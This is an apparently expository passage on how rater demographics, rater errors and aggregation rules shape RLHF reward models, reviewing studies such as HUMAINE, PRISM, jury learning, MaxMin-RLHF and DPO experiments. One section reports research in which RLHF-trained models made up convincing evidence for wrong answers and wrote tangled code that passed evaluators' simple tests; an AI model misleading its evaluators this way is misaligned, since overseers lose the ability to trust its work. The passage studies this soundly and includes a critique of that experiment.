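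Yet the same data show clear differences between countries. DeepSeek's models and the largest Qwen model ranked three or four places higher in the US than in the UK, while Claude Opus and OpenAI's chat models ranked three or four places higher in the UK. As Prolific points out, both results can be true, as they were for ratings of offence. A tilt of a few percentage points, like the one in the worked example, barely helps predict one person's vote but can move a model several places in a ranking where scores are close. A developer that hired only British raters would therefore train on a slightly different target from one that hired only Americans.

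HUMAINE is less informative about safety. Participants declared a tie 65% of the time when asked which model was better on trust, ethics and safety, compared with 10% when asked which was better overall. Health, sport, technology and cooking were among the most common subjects, and conversations about cooking rarely raise safety issues. Large differences between groups in judgments of harm, such as those in the DICES conversations, would hardly show up in such data.

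### What Republicans and Democrats see in the same answer

The same choice of everyday subjects may explain why raters' politics mattered so little in HUMAINE. The political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall tested its effect directly by putting 30 political questions to 24 models. They showed the answers, without the models' names, to 10,007 Americans, who compared them in pairs and judged their political slant. The researchers collected 180,126 judgments, according to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025).

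Republicans and Democrats mostly agreed on which way the models' answers leaned. On 18 of the 30 questions, both saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning, according to *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025). Republicans saw a stronger slant than Democrats did, and saw it in models from all eight companies, while Democrats saw one in models from seven. In a later round of the survey, which covered five major models available by late summer 2025, Democrats saw a left-wing slant in three, Hall reports in *AI's Political Architecture*.

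Republicans, Democrats and independents also all gave much higher quality scores to answers without a perceived slant. Partisanship still affected the scores, as members of each party rated answers that leaned their way higher than the other two groups did. The correlation between perceived slant and quality could mislead on its own, because someone who likes an answer may be less inclined to call it slanted. A second test is more convincing, in which the researchers instructed models to take a neutral stance. Respondents found the new answers less biased and of higher quality, and said they were more likely to use the model.

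If this holds for the people who produce training data, a pool with a partisan majority would not necessarily reward partisan answers, but it might still reward answers that only the majority regards as neutral. Hall cautions that perceived neutrality is a poor test when the facts are settled, since a correct answer can look biased to people who reject it. Most of the survey questions avoided this problem by asking about conflicts of values, such as whether the United States should keep the death penalty. People can accept the same evidence on that question and still disagree.

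### Confident answers and missed errors

Raters' backgrounds also differ in expertise, so some raters will be wrong. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, asked one group of crowdworkers to score answers from 1 to 5 for overall quality and a different group to mark specific errors in them. Refusals to answer lowered the quality score most, much more than factual errors did.

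In a second experiment, the researchers instructed the models to sound either authoritative or unsure. They then carefully checked a subset of answers themselves and compared their verdicts with those of the crowdworkers. Crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, and missed more of them when the answer sounded confident. They reported more factual errors in hesitant answers than in ordinary ones, although the researchers had found fewer in the hesitant answers. Scores for assertiveness and overall quality had a correlation of 0.68.

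That correlation cannot show how much confidence itself raises a score, because good answers may also sound more confident. The instruction to sound unsure also made models refuse 24% of the time, up from 3.5%, which would have lowered their quality scores even if confidence had no effect. The comparison between crowdworkers and researchers doesn't separate knowledge from effort, since crowdworkers might have caught more errors with more time, whatever their education.

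Asking raters to judge factual accuracy separately only partly solves the problem. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues included some answers to a different question. Crowdworkers correctly marked these as irrelevant, but also rated them as less factually accurate, even though being off topic doesn't make a statement false. Their general impression of the answer had influenced their judgment of its accuracy, which psychologists call a halo effect. Similarly, a single underlying factor accounts for 65% of the variation across the five ratings in HUMAINE.

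Raters' preference for long answers is less consistent. In a 2023 study by Kabir and colleagues, cited by Hosking and colleagues, people preferred ChatGPT's answers to programming questions over human ones 39% of the time, although 52% of ChatGPT's answers contained errors. Kabir and colleagues attributed this partly to ChatGPT's wordy, conversational style. In PRISM, longer answers scored slightly higher, but the researchers had told the models to keep to 50 words, so the shorter answers may have been too brief.

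The 2026 HUMAINE data, which come from newer models with no such limit, suggest that length no longer helps. Prolific had an AI system score each answer for several qualities, then estimated how a typical difference in each quality changed the odds of winning between equally strong models. Converted from odds to probabilities, an even contest becomes roughly:

| The answer scored higher for | Chance of winning |
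|---|---|
| Achieving the user's goal | 56% |
| Flattery and undue agreement | 53% |
| Length | 49% |
| Confidence that matches the evidence | 48% |

Raters rewarded substance most, but they also slightly favored flattery and slightly penalized appropriate caution. These scores depend on the accuracy of the AI system that assigned them. Still, the penalty for caution fits what Hosking and colleagues found three years earlier with much weaker models.

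### Whether RLHF makes errors harder to spot

A chatbot that learns from such ratings could become more persuasive without becoming more accurate. This seemed to happen in an experiment that Wen, Zhong and colleagues reported in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). They trained small models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs, and had people judge the models' work before and after RLHF. Thirty-five native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to judge each answer about a story. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to judge each program and could run tests.

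In one version of the story task, the reward model was trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where users compare models. RLHF raised the share of answers that evaluators accepted by 9.4 percentage points, while the share of correct answers hardly changed. On questions the model got wrong both before and after training, evaluators accepted 46.7% of its answers before training and 70.2% after. For programs, the figure rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. The trained models made up more convincing evidence for wrong answers and wrote tangled programs that passed the simple tests evaluators tended to try. These evaluators had some relevant skill but were still misled when time was short.

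Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems in the experiment's code. It cut the stories so short that, by their estimate, 86 to 88% of examples no longer contained enough information to identify the right answer, and it never gave the reward model the story. The chatbot therefore usually could not learn to answer correctly, and the reward model could score arguments only on how good they sounded. The code also truncated around a third of the programming problems.

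When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full stories, switched to a newer model and let it reason before answering, RLHF raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They repeated only one of the three setups and did not rerun the human evaluation. Their critique does not dispute Wen and colleagues' finding that people accepted more wrong answers from the trained models, but it does undermine the claim that ordinary RLHF was the cause.

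The remaining evidence shows how training can go wrong when nothing in the process checks the facts. Something similar may happen to a reward model if its raters cannot tell a right answer from a plausible one, but neither paper tested raters with different levels of expertise.

### Comparing lay and expert raters

More recent comparisons of lay and expert raters are small. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), ten laypeople and five physicians rated chatbots' answers to the sort of medical questions patients ask. The laypeople gave all three chatbots similar, favourable ratings. The ChatGPT answers that physicians considered more accurate and complete tended to be harder for laypeople to understand. Laypeople put more trust in the Gemini answers that physicians considered more accurate. Ten people, most of them young European women, are too few to settle whether patients can recognise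 good medical advice, but the results give no reason to assume that patients' approval is a reliable sign of accuracy.

In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 reply to Reddit posts from people in distress. The model was told to act as a close friend, told to act as a therapist, or given no role. Two raters with clinical training and 94 American adults without it looked for signs that a reply endorsed the poster's account of events, for example by agreeing that someone else was to blame. Such agreement can comfort people, but it can also reinforce a mistaken and distressing interpretation.

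Of the 30 cases where both clinical raters had found endorsement, a majority of the lay raters spotted it in 18 (60%). With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 42 to 75%. Lay raters also found the friend's and the therapist's replies about equally helpful, although a larger analysis by AI judges had found more endorsement in the friend's. That difference was modest, so it would probably not change overall scores much.

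The clinical raters are also an imperfect standard. Their kappa was only 0.40 for endorsement, compared with 0.80 for how soothing a reply was. Chi and colleagues also note that endorsement may be the right response to someone who has suffered real mistreatment. Clinicians may be better at noticing when a reply takes sides, but whether a chatbot should ever do so is partly a question of values.

### Telling a difference in values from a mistake

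One way to tell whether a preference reflects a rater's knowledge or their values is to ask whether they would change their choice after learning a relevant fact. Someone who prefers a confident answer about a medicine will usually drop it on learning that the dose is dangerous, so a pharmacist's rating of that answer should count for more than a layperson's. Someone who prefers an answer opposing the death penalty may know all the evidence and keep the same view. A criminologist can correct a false claim about deterrence, but has no special authority over whether the state should execute people.

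PRISM offers some evidence that raters who reward factual errors are making a mistake by their own standards. Its participants came from many countries and nearly all said that accuracy was important, so a rater who rewards a confident falsehood is probably not applying a different culture's idea of a good answer. This evidence is limited because what participants said in the survey matched only weakly with the reasons they later gave for choosing particular answers. Some may value accuracy in principle but give more weight to tone in practice.

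Language and local knowledge can make a mistake look like a cultural difference, or the reverse. A rater working in a second language may miss a subtle error or prefer simpler wording, which would look like a national preference in a comparison between countries. A rater who lives in Lagos may reject an answer about Nigerian law because it is wrong, while raters elsewhere accept it. The Lagos rater is an expert on this question, with or without formal qualifications, but their correct judgment would count as an outlier in a majority vote.

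The available studies provide little evidence of how often this happens. PRISM recruited only English speakers, HUMAINE recruited only people in the UK and US, and Hosking and Wen both required native English speakers. None of them can show which answers people prefer when they use a chatbot in Hindi, Arabic or Yoruba.

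## How many ratings become one reward, and what averaging loses

A developer has to combine many people's ratings into one training target, a step called aggregation. Sometimes the rule is explicit, as when five people label a comment and the majority's label goes into the dataset. In RLHF, the developer usually trains one reward model on everyone's pooled preference pairs, and the training penalty determines how those preferences are combined, even if the developer never explicitly chooses a rule.

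### One reward for two groups

Suppose a rater pool contains several groups, and each group has its own probability of preferring answer A to answer B. If each comparison comes from a random rater, the dataset as a whole has this probability:

P(A over B) = sum over groups of (group's share of ratings × group's probability of preferring A)

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) showed that an ordinary reward model learns this weighted average. If A wins a share p of the comparisons and the reward model predicts a share q, the average penalty is −p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q), which is smallest when q equals p. The groups affect the penalty only through p, so any two pools with the same p produce the same reward.

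Take a pool in which 80% of raters prefer A 70% of the time, while the other 20% prefer B 95% of the time.

P(A over B) = 0.8 × 0.70 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.57

Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a 0.57 probability of choosing A corresponds to a reward gap of ln(0.57/0.43), or 0.28, in favour of A. A reward model trained on the majority alone would have a gap of 0.85 in favour of A, and one trained on the minority alone would have a gap of 2.94 in favour of B. The pooled model predicts that a member of the minority would choose A 57% of the time, when the true figure is 5%. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, describe such a reward as the utility of a "mythical" user.

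The result depends on who is recruited. If the minority made up 31% of the pool instead of 20%, A would win just under half the comparisons and B would get the higher reward, even though no rater's preferences had changed.

Chakraborty and colleagues used GPT-4 to simulate raters from two groups with different tastes, then varied the groups' relative sizes. When the groups were equal in size, a single reward model predicted one group's choices with 67% accuracy and the other's with 70%. When one group was ten times as large as the other, accuracy rose to 72% for the larger group and fell to 42% for the smaller one, which is worse than chance. Real groups probably differ less consistently than these simulated ones.

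### How training amplifies a small lead

A lead of 57 to 43 is modest, but the last step of RLHF can make it much larger. In that step, the algorithm looks for the chatbot that maximises

average reward − β × KL

KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the measure of drift from the starting model (the reference model), and β sets how much drifting costs. The exact solution makes each answer's probability proportional to

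reference probability × e^(reward/β)

With two answers, the odds of A over B are therefore the starting odds multiplied by e^(reward gap/β). If the reference model gives A and B equally often and β is 0.1, the reward gap of 0.282 makes the odds e^2.82, or about 17 to 1. A then makes up about 94% of the chatbot's outputs.

Developers typically set β between 0.01 and 0.1, according to *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025). This raises the odds found in the ratings to a power between 10 and 100. In the paper's example, with β at 0.1, an answer that 80% of people prefer makes up 99.9999% of outputs.

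A majority vote amplifies the lead before training even starts. Suppose the dataset contains many items like this one, and five random raters settle each item by majority vote. A then wins an item if it gets at least three of the five votes:

10 × 0.57³ × 0.43² + 5 × 0.57⁴ × 0.43 + 0.57⁵ ≈ 0.63

The reward gap rises from 0.28 to 0.53, which is enough for A to make up more than 99% of outputs. More raters per item would make the distortion worse, because a larger group's vote is more likely to match the majority preference in the whole pool. With 101 raters per item, A would win about 92% of the labels.

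| A's share of outputs | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer keeps every rating | 57% | 94% | nearly 100% |
| Five raters vote on each item | 63% | over 99% | nearly 100% |

These figures assume that the reward model fits the pooled preferences exactly, that the chatbot can produce any mixture of the two answers, and that training continues until it reaches the optimum. Real training may not meet these conditions. Many prompts appear only once, with one person's rating, so the reward model must estimate the gap between the two answers from similar prompts and may get it wrong. Developers can also stop training early to prevent over-optimisation. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, infer from public information that OpenAI has done this. They point out that stopping early only limits how far the chatbot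 moves towards a lopsided target.

The result also depends on the reference model. If that model gave A only 10% of the time, the same ratings and β of 0.1 would raise A to 65% instead of 94%. Pretraining can therefore hide much of the raters' influence or exaggerate it.

Amplification occurs even when the reward model represents the raters perfectly, so better ratings would not prevent it. Xiao et al. and Slocum et al. both propose changing the penalty so that it rewards variety in the chatbot's answers. At the right setting, the outputs would match the raters' proportions, here 57% A and 43% B. When Xiao et al. tried this on two small models, the mismatch between the chatbot's answers and the reward model's preferences fell by only about 29% in one and 41% in the other.

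Slocum and colleagues got the best results from a compromise between ordinary training and full proportionality. One reason may be that some disagreement in the ratings is random error, which amplifying the majority helps remove. Another drawback of proportional output is that the chatbot gives B to a random 43% of users, whichever group they belong to. This may be fine for a choice between two styles of poem, but if 43% of raters are wrong about a medicine's dosage, the chatbot shouldn't repeat their error 43% of the time.

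### Rankings of three or more answers

With two answers, pooled training favours whichever wins more comparisons. For three or more, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that an ordinary reward model ranks answers by their Borda count when the data do not record the differences between raters. The Borda count is a voting rule that scores each candidate by its average success against the others. The proof assumes unlimited data, with every pair of answers equally common, and a reward model that can give any score to any answer.

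Suppose 60% of raters rank three answers A, B, C, from best to worst, and 40% rank them B, C, A. The shares of comparisons that each answer wins are:

| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

B gets the highest reward, although 60% of raters prefer A to B. Many people would call this a good compromise, since nobody ranks B last. A would have won if the developer had left out C, which nobody ranks first, and compared only A and B. The choice of answers to show raters can therefore decide which group's favorite gets the highest reward.

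Raters could also exploit the rule. If the 60% falsely ranked C above B, B's average would fall to 40% and their favourite, A, would come first. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that voting theorists have long known of this incentive to misreport. Most paid raters have little to gain from misreporting, but people who rate a chatbot because they care how it treats a particular subject might have more.

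### Losing the strength of a preference

Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions and learns from its customers' feedback. Most of the customers come from wealthy families. The wealthy customers prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. This slightly improves the answers for the majority, but poorer students lose information they need to pay for college.

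The two groups in the earlier example can produce a similar result. Suppose each group's reward gap (0.85 in favour of A, 2.94 in favour of B) measures how much its members care, and the two numbers are comparable. With an 80/20 split, the average gap favours A by 0.09. With a 75/25 split, it favours B by 0.10, but raters still prefer A in 54% of comparisons. If the model starts out producing A and B equally often and β is 0.1, A would then make up 82% of outputs after training, even though B is better on average.

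Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always rank answers by how much they benefit people on average (their average utility) using anonymous comparisons, even with unlimited data. Ordinary training does get this ranking right when the differences between raters behave like the same random noise for every answer, but two groups with consistently opposed views break that condition.

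Gölz and colleagues calculated how large the loss can be. In their model, each user has a utility between 0 and 1 for each answer and chooses between answers by the Bradley-Terry formula, after multiplying the utility gap by a number, here called s. A high s means that people nearly always choose the answer that is better for them. The distortion of a training method is the worst case, over all possible populations, of

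best achievable average utility / average utility under the method

A distortion of 1 would be perfect. If each user provides one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(s/2) × (1 + e^−s) / (1 − e^−s)

A user who values one answer at 1 and another at 0 picks the better one 73% of the time when s is 1 and 99% of the time when s is 5. The bound rises from 1.08 to 2.5, and at 2.5 the average user gets, in the worst case, about 40% of the possible benefit. Decisive raters make the bound worse because someone who nearly always chooses their favourite gives little information about how strongly they prefer it.

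The proof uses a population whose choices split about evenly in every comparison. Suppose s is 5 and there are many possible answers. A minority of 20% value A at 1 and everything else at 0, while the other 80% value A at 0 and everything else at 0.1. The minority nearly always chooses A, and the majority rejects it 62% of the time, so A wins about half its comparisons, as does every other answer. Nothing in the data distinguishes A from the other answers, although its average utility is 0.20 and that of every other answer is 0.08.

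Ordinary RLHF and DPO can do much worse than this limit. If the chatbot has to stay close to its reference model, their distortion can grow exponentially with s, and for some ways of choosing which answers to compare, it has no upper limit. Nash learning from human feedback achieves the best possible bound. It looks for a mixture of answers that no other permitted mixture would beat in head-to-head comparisons, rather than fitting one reward. These results describe the worst case for a single prompt, so they do not show how much benefit users of real chatbots lose.

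### Predicting each rater separately

A developer can avoid averaging ratings early by predicting how each rater would judge an item and then combining the predictions. Gordon, Patel and colleagues did this for toxicity filters in *Jury Learning* (2022), using 107,620 social media comments, each rated from 0 to 4 by five people from a pool of about 17,000. Their model uses a new comment's text and a rater's identity and recorded demographics to predict the score that rater would give.

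The operator of a website then chooses the makeup of a jury, for example six women and six men, evenly split between four ethnic groups. The software draws matching raters at random, predicts their scores and averages them. It repeats this with many juries of the same makeup and takes the median of their averages, so a few bad predictions have little effect.

Gordon and colleagues asked 18 moderators of online communities to design juries. The proportion of non-white members in these juries was 2.9 times that in the original dataset, and the proportion of non-binary members was 31.5 times as high. Using the juries changed 14% of the classifications. Their model predicted individual jurors' scores with an average error of 0.62 points, compared with 1.05 for a standard model that gives one score for everyone. The changes show that the choice of jury affects the classifications, but not that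 the new ones were better, since there is no agreed correct answer to compare them with.

Jury learning requires demographic information about each rater and enough raters in every group to fill the jury's seats. It also replaces people with predictions of how they would rate, and these may be poor for raters who gave few ratings or who differ from others in their group.

In *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives*, Xu, Derricks and colleagues (2025) tried to capture patterns that members of a group share. Their system, DEM-MoE, contains several small networks called experts. For each rating, a gate uses the text and the rater's identity and demographics to select two or three experts, then combines their predictions. Raters from similar backgrounds can share an expert, so the system can learn from their combined ratings.

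DEM-MoE predicted ratings better than all the other models compared, including jury learning, for every demographic group in the toxicity dataset that Gordon's team had used. It also did well on offensive comments and on conversations between doctors and patients. It did worse than a fine-tuned Llama model on the DICES safety conversations, where demographics were weak predictors of ratings. A developer would have to check whether demographics predict ratings before adopting the more complex model.

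These results seem to conflict with those of Orlikowski and colleagues, who found that demographics added almost nothing once a model was given each rater's identity. Xu and colleagues attribute the difference to the structure of their system, DEM-MoE. But DEM-MoE also receives each rater's identity, and 92% of raters in the offensiveness data overlapped between training and testing, so some of its success may come from learning individual habits. The toxicity result is stronger evidence for group patterns because only 40% of raters overlapped in that data.

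Some differences between raters concern only how they use a scale. One person gives a decent answer 60 out of 100, and another gives it 85. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, corrects for this by fitting a line for each rater:

score = slope × reward + offset

The offset reflects how generous the rater is, and the slope shows how much their scores rise as the reward rises. Estimates from a handful of ratings are unreliable, so PEBS moves them towards the average for the pool. The weight it gives to the rater's own estimate is

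variance between raters / (variance between raters + uncertainty of the estimate)

If the two quantities are equal, the weight is one half, so PEBS treats a rater who seems 20 points more generous than average as 10 points more generous.

On PRISM, the typical error in predicting a person's scores fell by 8.58%, from 25.52 to 23.33 points out of 100. The offsets alone reduced it by 7.46%. As long as slopes are positive, the correction changes a rater's predicted scores but not which of two answers the rater is predicted to prefer. Accuracy on preference pairs therefore stayed at 68.3%, and PEBS would not settle a disagreement like the one between the 80% and the 20%.

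PEBS needs a stable ID for each rater and at least five ratings from each. It made predictions worse for 28% of raters. It also pulls its estimates for people with few ratings furthest towards the average, so if those people come disproportionately from under-represented groups, the correction could erase real differences. Raj also tested whether six characteristics, including age, region and politics, could replace the individual corrections. Only gender had a statistically reliable effect, and it explained less than 2% of the variation in offsets.

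A reward model can flag answers that divide people even if the developer has no rater IDs. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained one to predict a range of scores for each answer instead of a single number. They tested it on Anthropic's data, in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. In one version, the answers could explain 89% of the variation for the helpfulness ratings and 77% for the harmlessness ratings, but only 53% when the researchers combined them. A wide range is a reason to look more closely but, like a low kappa, does not show why raters disagree.

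### Training for the worst-off group, or for each group

Developers who can predict what different groups want must still decide what the chatbot should do. Chakraborty and colleagues propose improving the result for whichever group is worst off. Their method, MaxMin-RLHF, starts with several reward models and assigns each rater to the one that best predicts their choices. It retrains each model on its assigned raters' choices, then repeats both steps until the assignments stop changing. It then trains the chatbot in rounds, each time finding the group with the lowest average reward and adjusting the chatbot to raise that group's reward.

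In a small test with GPT-2, 80% of the simulated raters wanted positive film reviews and 20% wanted short ones. Ordinary RLHF produced positive but long reviews, while MaxMin-RLHF produced reviews that were both positive and short. In a test with a larger model and two simulated groups, ordinary RLHF with a 10:1 split beat the starting model 56% of the time by the larger group's standards and 45% by the smaller group's. MaxMin-RLHF beat it 58% and 56% of the time. This second test is weak evidence about real people because GPT-4 both simulated the raters and judged the results, and there were only 50 prompts.

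The method needs several ratings from each person and a reward model for each group, and the developer has to choose the number of groups in advance. The film reviews were also an easy case, because a review can be both positive and short.

When groups want incompatible answers, the developer must decide how to compare their rewards. Each reward model's zero point is arbitrary because only the gaps between its scores matter. In the 80/20 example, suppose the developer ignores the penalty for drifting and sets each group's least favourite answer to zero. Maximising the reward of the worse-off group would then give A 78% of outputs. If the developer instead set each group's favourite answer to zero, the same rule would give A only 22%.

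A chatbot with information about its users can give different users different mixtures. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, extend Nash learning to learn a policy that depends on which groups a user belongs to. Their algorithm achieves the best possible distortion bound for every named group at once, even when groups overlap. They tested it on people's ratings of four coffees, simulating one comparison per person. Distortion for the worst-off group averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 for ordinary Nash learning.

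Coffee is a convenient test because people's ratings directly show how much they like each coffee, but a group's taste in coffee is less sensitive than its views on abortion. The developer must define the groups before training and know which group each user belongs to when the chatbot answers. For politics or religion, that means collecting or guessing private information, and the chatbot could give people with different views different accounts of the same dispute.

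### Equal approval for political answers

In *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (2025), Jonathan Stray of the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence proposes that AI answer political questions with a single response that both sides consider fair. He calls this standard maximum equal approval. A developer asks people on each side of an issue, through a survey, whether an answer fairly includes their perspective. The best answer has the highest approval that all sides can reach equally.

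*Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) turns this into a formal rule for two sides. The 2026 definition first excludes any answer that another answer beats on one side's approval without doing worse on the other's. Of those left, it picks the answer with the smallest difference in approval. Suppose a survey gives these results:

| Answer | Left approves | Right approves | Average in a pool that is 80% left |
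|---|---|---|---|
| Argues for the left's position | 85% | 20% | 72% |
| Presents both positions | 65% | 62% | 64% |
| Declines to discuss it | 30% | 30% | 30% |

Averaging over the pool favours the one-sided answer. The rule excludes the refusal, despite its perfect balance, because both sides prefer the answer that presents both positions. It then picks the two-sided answer, whose approval rates are only three points apart. In the 2026 evaluation, answers with arguments from both sides most often scored highest.

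The standard works partly because two people who disagree about the death penalty can both say that an answer represents them fairly, though no answer could take both their sides. Stray rejects the simpler goal of a chatbot that never changes anyone's vote, because such a chatbot would have to withhold good arguments or even lie.

Equal approval requires surveying each side again for every kind of question. It also shares the weakness Hall saw in perceived neutrality, since a vague answer may be rated higher than an accurate one when the facts are settled. Stanford HAI's *Toward Political Neutrality in AI* (2025) concludes that true political neutrality is impossible and that developers can only approximate it.

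### Who chooses the groups and weights

Under all these methods, someone still has to decide whose disagreement counts. A website operator assigns the seats on a jury. Equal approval gives a side with 20% of the population as much weight as a side with 80%, and the survey's designer decides which positions count as sides. If a small extreme movement counts as a side, it can block an answer that nearly everyone else accepts.

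Dividing raters into finer groups does not remove the problem. Ten yes-or-no characteristics define 1,024 combinations, so a pool of 1,000 raters would have less than one person per combination on average. MaxMin-RLHF groups people by their choices rather than by census categories, but if a developer sets the number of groups to two, a third group may be merged into one of them. PEBS needs no groups, but it still pulls unusual raters towards the pool's average, which depends on who is in the pool.

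The same objection applies to ordinary pooling, which weights each group by its share of the ratings. That share can depend on which country a vendor recruits in, who accepts the pay and who works fastest. Coyne's three purposes for ratings imply different weights. If raters only stand in for the designers, the designers may set the weights. If raters supply evidence about harm, the people most likely to be hurt may deserve extra weight. If raters have authority over a political question, the developer has the weakest claim to set the weights, because it would be deciding how much each person's vote counts.

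## What happens to a model when only its raters change

Because training aggregates raters' judgments, a different rater pool should produce a different chatbot. To test this, researchers can train two copies of a model in the same way, on judgments of the same answers to the same prompts, changing only the raters. They also need to compare copies trained on ratings from different samples of the same group, which will differ somewhat because each sample has its quirks and training involves chance. A difference between groups means little unless it is larger than the difference within a group.

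### Women and men, liberals and conservatives

*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment of this kind with real raters. The researchers collected 1,761 answers to prompts about gender from a 7-billion-parameter model without safety filtering. To vary the answers, they told the model to respond to some prompts as a Republican voter, a believer in patriarchy or an empathetic person. Then 1,095 people in the United States and Germany each read five answers in English or German. They used a five-point agreement scale to rate whether each answer was toxic, whether it was emotionally aware, and whether it was sensitive, stereotyped or helpful. This produced 27,375 ratings, or 5,475 for each quality.

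According to the abstract, men rated the answers 18% less toxic than women did. The 18% is a difference in odds, and the difference in probability is smaller. If a woman has a 50% chance of agreeing that an answer is toxic, a man of the same age group, politics, ethnicity and country has a 45% chance. Conservatives had 27% higher odds than liberals of giving a higher rating for emotional awareness, which would raise a 50% chance to 56%. Black raters had 44% higher odds than White raters, which would raise a 50% chance to 59%.

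These differences are probably real. Of the 70 comparisons between groups in the tables of the paper's extended version, seven were statistically significant, all with p-values of about 0.01 or less. Chance alone would produce fewer than one p-value that low on average. The analysis also allowed for differences between individual raters, unlike Pei and Jurgens's. Germans and Americans did not differ significantly on any of the five qualities.

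The researchers then used DPO to train seven open models with between 1 and 14 billion parameters. For each comparison, they built one training set from each group's ratings, with the same number of ratings in both. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, scored the trained models' answers for toxicity from 0 to 1 and marked each answer as emotionally aware or not. Averaged over the seven models, the differences were:

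| Whose ratings trained the models | Quality scored | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Women's minus men's | Toxicity | −0.035 |
| Liberals' minus conservatives' | Emotional awareness | +0.049 |
| White raters' minus Black raters' | Emotional awareness | +0.046 |

All three were statistically significant. A difference of 0.049 in emotional awareness means that about five more answers in every hundred received the mark.

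Whether these gaps are large depends on how much training changed the models overall. Training on everyone's toxicity ratings lowered toxicity by 0.242, and the difference between using women's and men's ratings was about a seventh of that. Training on everyone's emotional awareness ratings raised emotional awareness by only 0.083, and the gaps between political groups and between ethnic groups were more than half that size.

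### Why the more generous groups' models scored lower

Conservative and Black raters were more likely to call an answer emotionally aware, yet the models trained on their feedback scored lower on emotional awareness. These findings can both be true because preference pairs do not record how generous a rater is overall. If a strict rater gives a warm answer 4 out of 5 and a curt answer 2, and a generous rater gives them 5 and 3, both raters produce the same preference pair.

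Generous ratings can still weaken training towards warmth. If a rater gives both answers 5, the ratings contain no preference for the model to learn from. Groups may also disagree about which answers are emotionally aware. Ali and colleagues favour this second kind of explanation, that groups differ in how they evaluate harm and emotional quality, but their experiment can't distinguish it from the first.

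The judge, GPT-4o-mini, may also have contributed to the differences in scores, because it applied a single standard of emotional awareness to every model. If that standard is closer to the views of liberal and White raters, models trained on their ratings will score higher even if every group got the behaviour it asked for. The researchers compared GPT-4o-mini's scores with the judgments of two human experts on 50 answers and found 85% agreement. This supports the scores in general, but it doesn't show whether Black users would find the model trained by Black raters less emotionally aware. Testing that would have required showing the trained models' answers to new raters from each group. Without that test, the lower scores are not evidence that conservative or Black raters gave worse feedback.

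The groups also rated partly different answers, because each participant rated five drawn at random from a common pool. The 138 Black participants supplied at most 690 ratings of emotional awareness. If the White raters' training set was the same size, on average only about a third of the answers in one set would appear in the other. Some of the difference between the models could therefore come from which answers each group saw.

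The same pattern appeared in seven models, so it probably does not depend on the choice of model. But all seven learned from the same samples of ratings, and the pattern might not hold for another 138 people. Raters within each group often disagreed about toxicity (Krippendorff's alpha was between 0.33 and 0.44), so models trained on a second sample from the same group could easily have learned something different. Ali and colleagues did not measure this difference by training models on two samples from one group.

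### Rating scales and disagreement

Ali and colleagues also kept all the raters and changed how they combined the toxicity ratings. Most answers had two or more different ratings. The researchers tried five ways of dealing with this, again training seven models on each version of the data. The versions contained very different amounts of data:

| Ratings used for training | Approximate number of labels | Change in toxicity |
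|---|---|---|
| Every rating | 5,475 | −0.242 |
| The average for each answer | 1,761 | −0.229 |
| The majority's rating for each answer | 1,761 | −0.158 |
| One person's rating for each answer | 1,761 | −0.146 |
| Only answers on which all raters agreed | 260 | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than majority voting did, and six times as much as requiring unanimity. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries useful information and that majority votes suppress minority perspectives. But the unanimous set had about a twentieth as many labels as the full set, so it would probably have done badly whatever the raters disagreed about.

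Averaging and majority voting are a fairer comparison, since both leave one label per answer. Averaging did much better, so the number of labels cannot be the whole explanation. But majority voting may have done poorly because there was often no majority, with about three raters per answer and a five-point scale. Two raters might choose "agree" and "neutral", or three might choose three different points. The researchers broke such ties at random, so majority voting often came down to one person's rating, and it gave nearly the same result as using a single rating. An average of three ratings is less noisy than a single rating, even if the raters all belong to one group and differ only through carelessness.

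The results are therefore a good reason not to discard ratings, but weaker evidence that minority views themselves made the models less toxic. To test that, the researchers would need to compare a model trained without a particular minority's ratings with one trained without the same number of randomly chosen ratings.

A finer rating scale also seemed to help. The five-point scale reduced toxicity by 0.242, a three-point scale by 0.225 and a yes-or-no scale by 0.198. A finer scale can reveal a preference that a coarser one hides, for example between an answer that someone strongly agrees is toxic and one that they merely agree is toxic. However, every participant had used the five-point scale, and the researchers merged the categories afterwards. For the yes-or-no version they also dropped every "neutral" rating, which left less data. Nobody knows how the people who gave those ratings would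 have answered if they had been made to choose yes or no. The experiment therefore shows what is lost when developers discard detail after collecting it, as Anthropic did when it reduced its eight-point comparisons to simple choices, but not what would happen if they asked a simpler question from the start.

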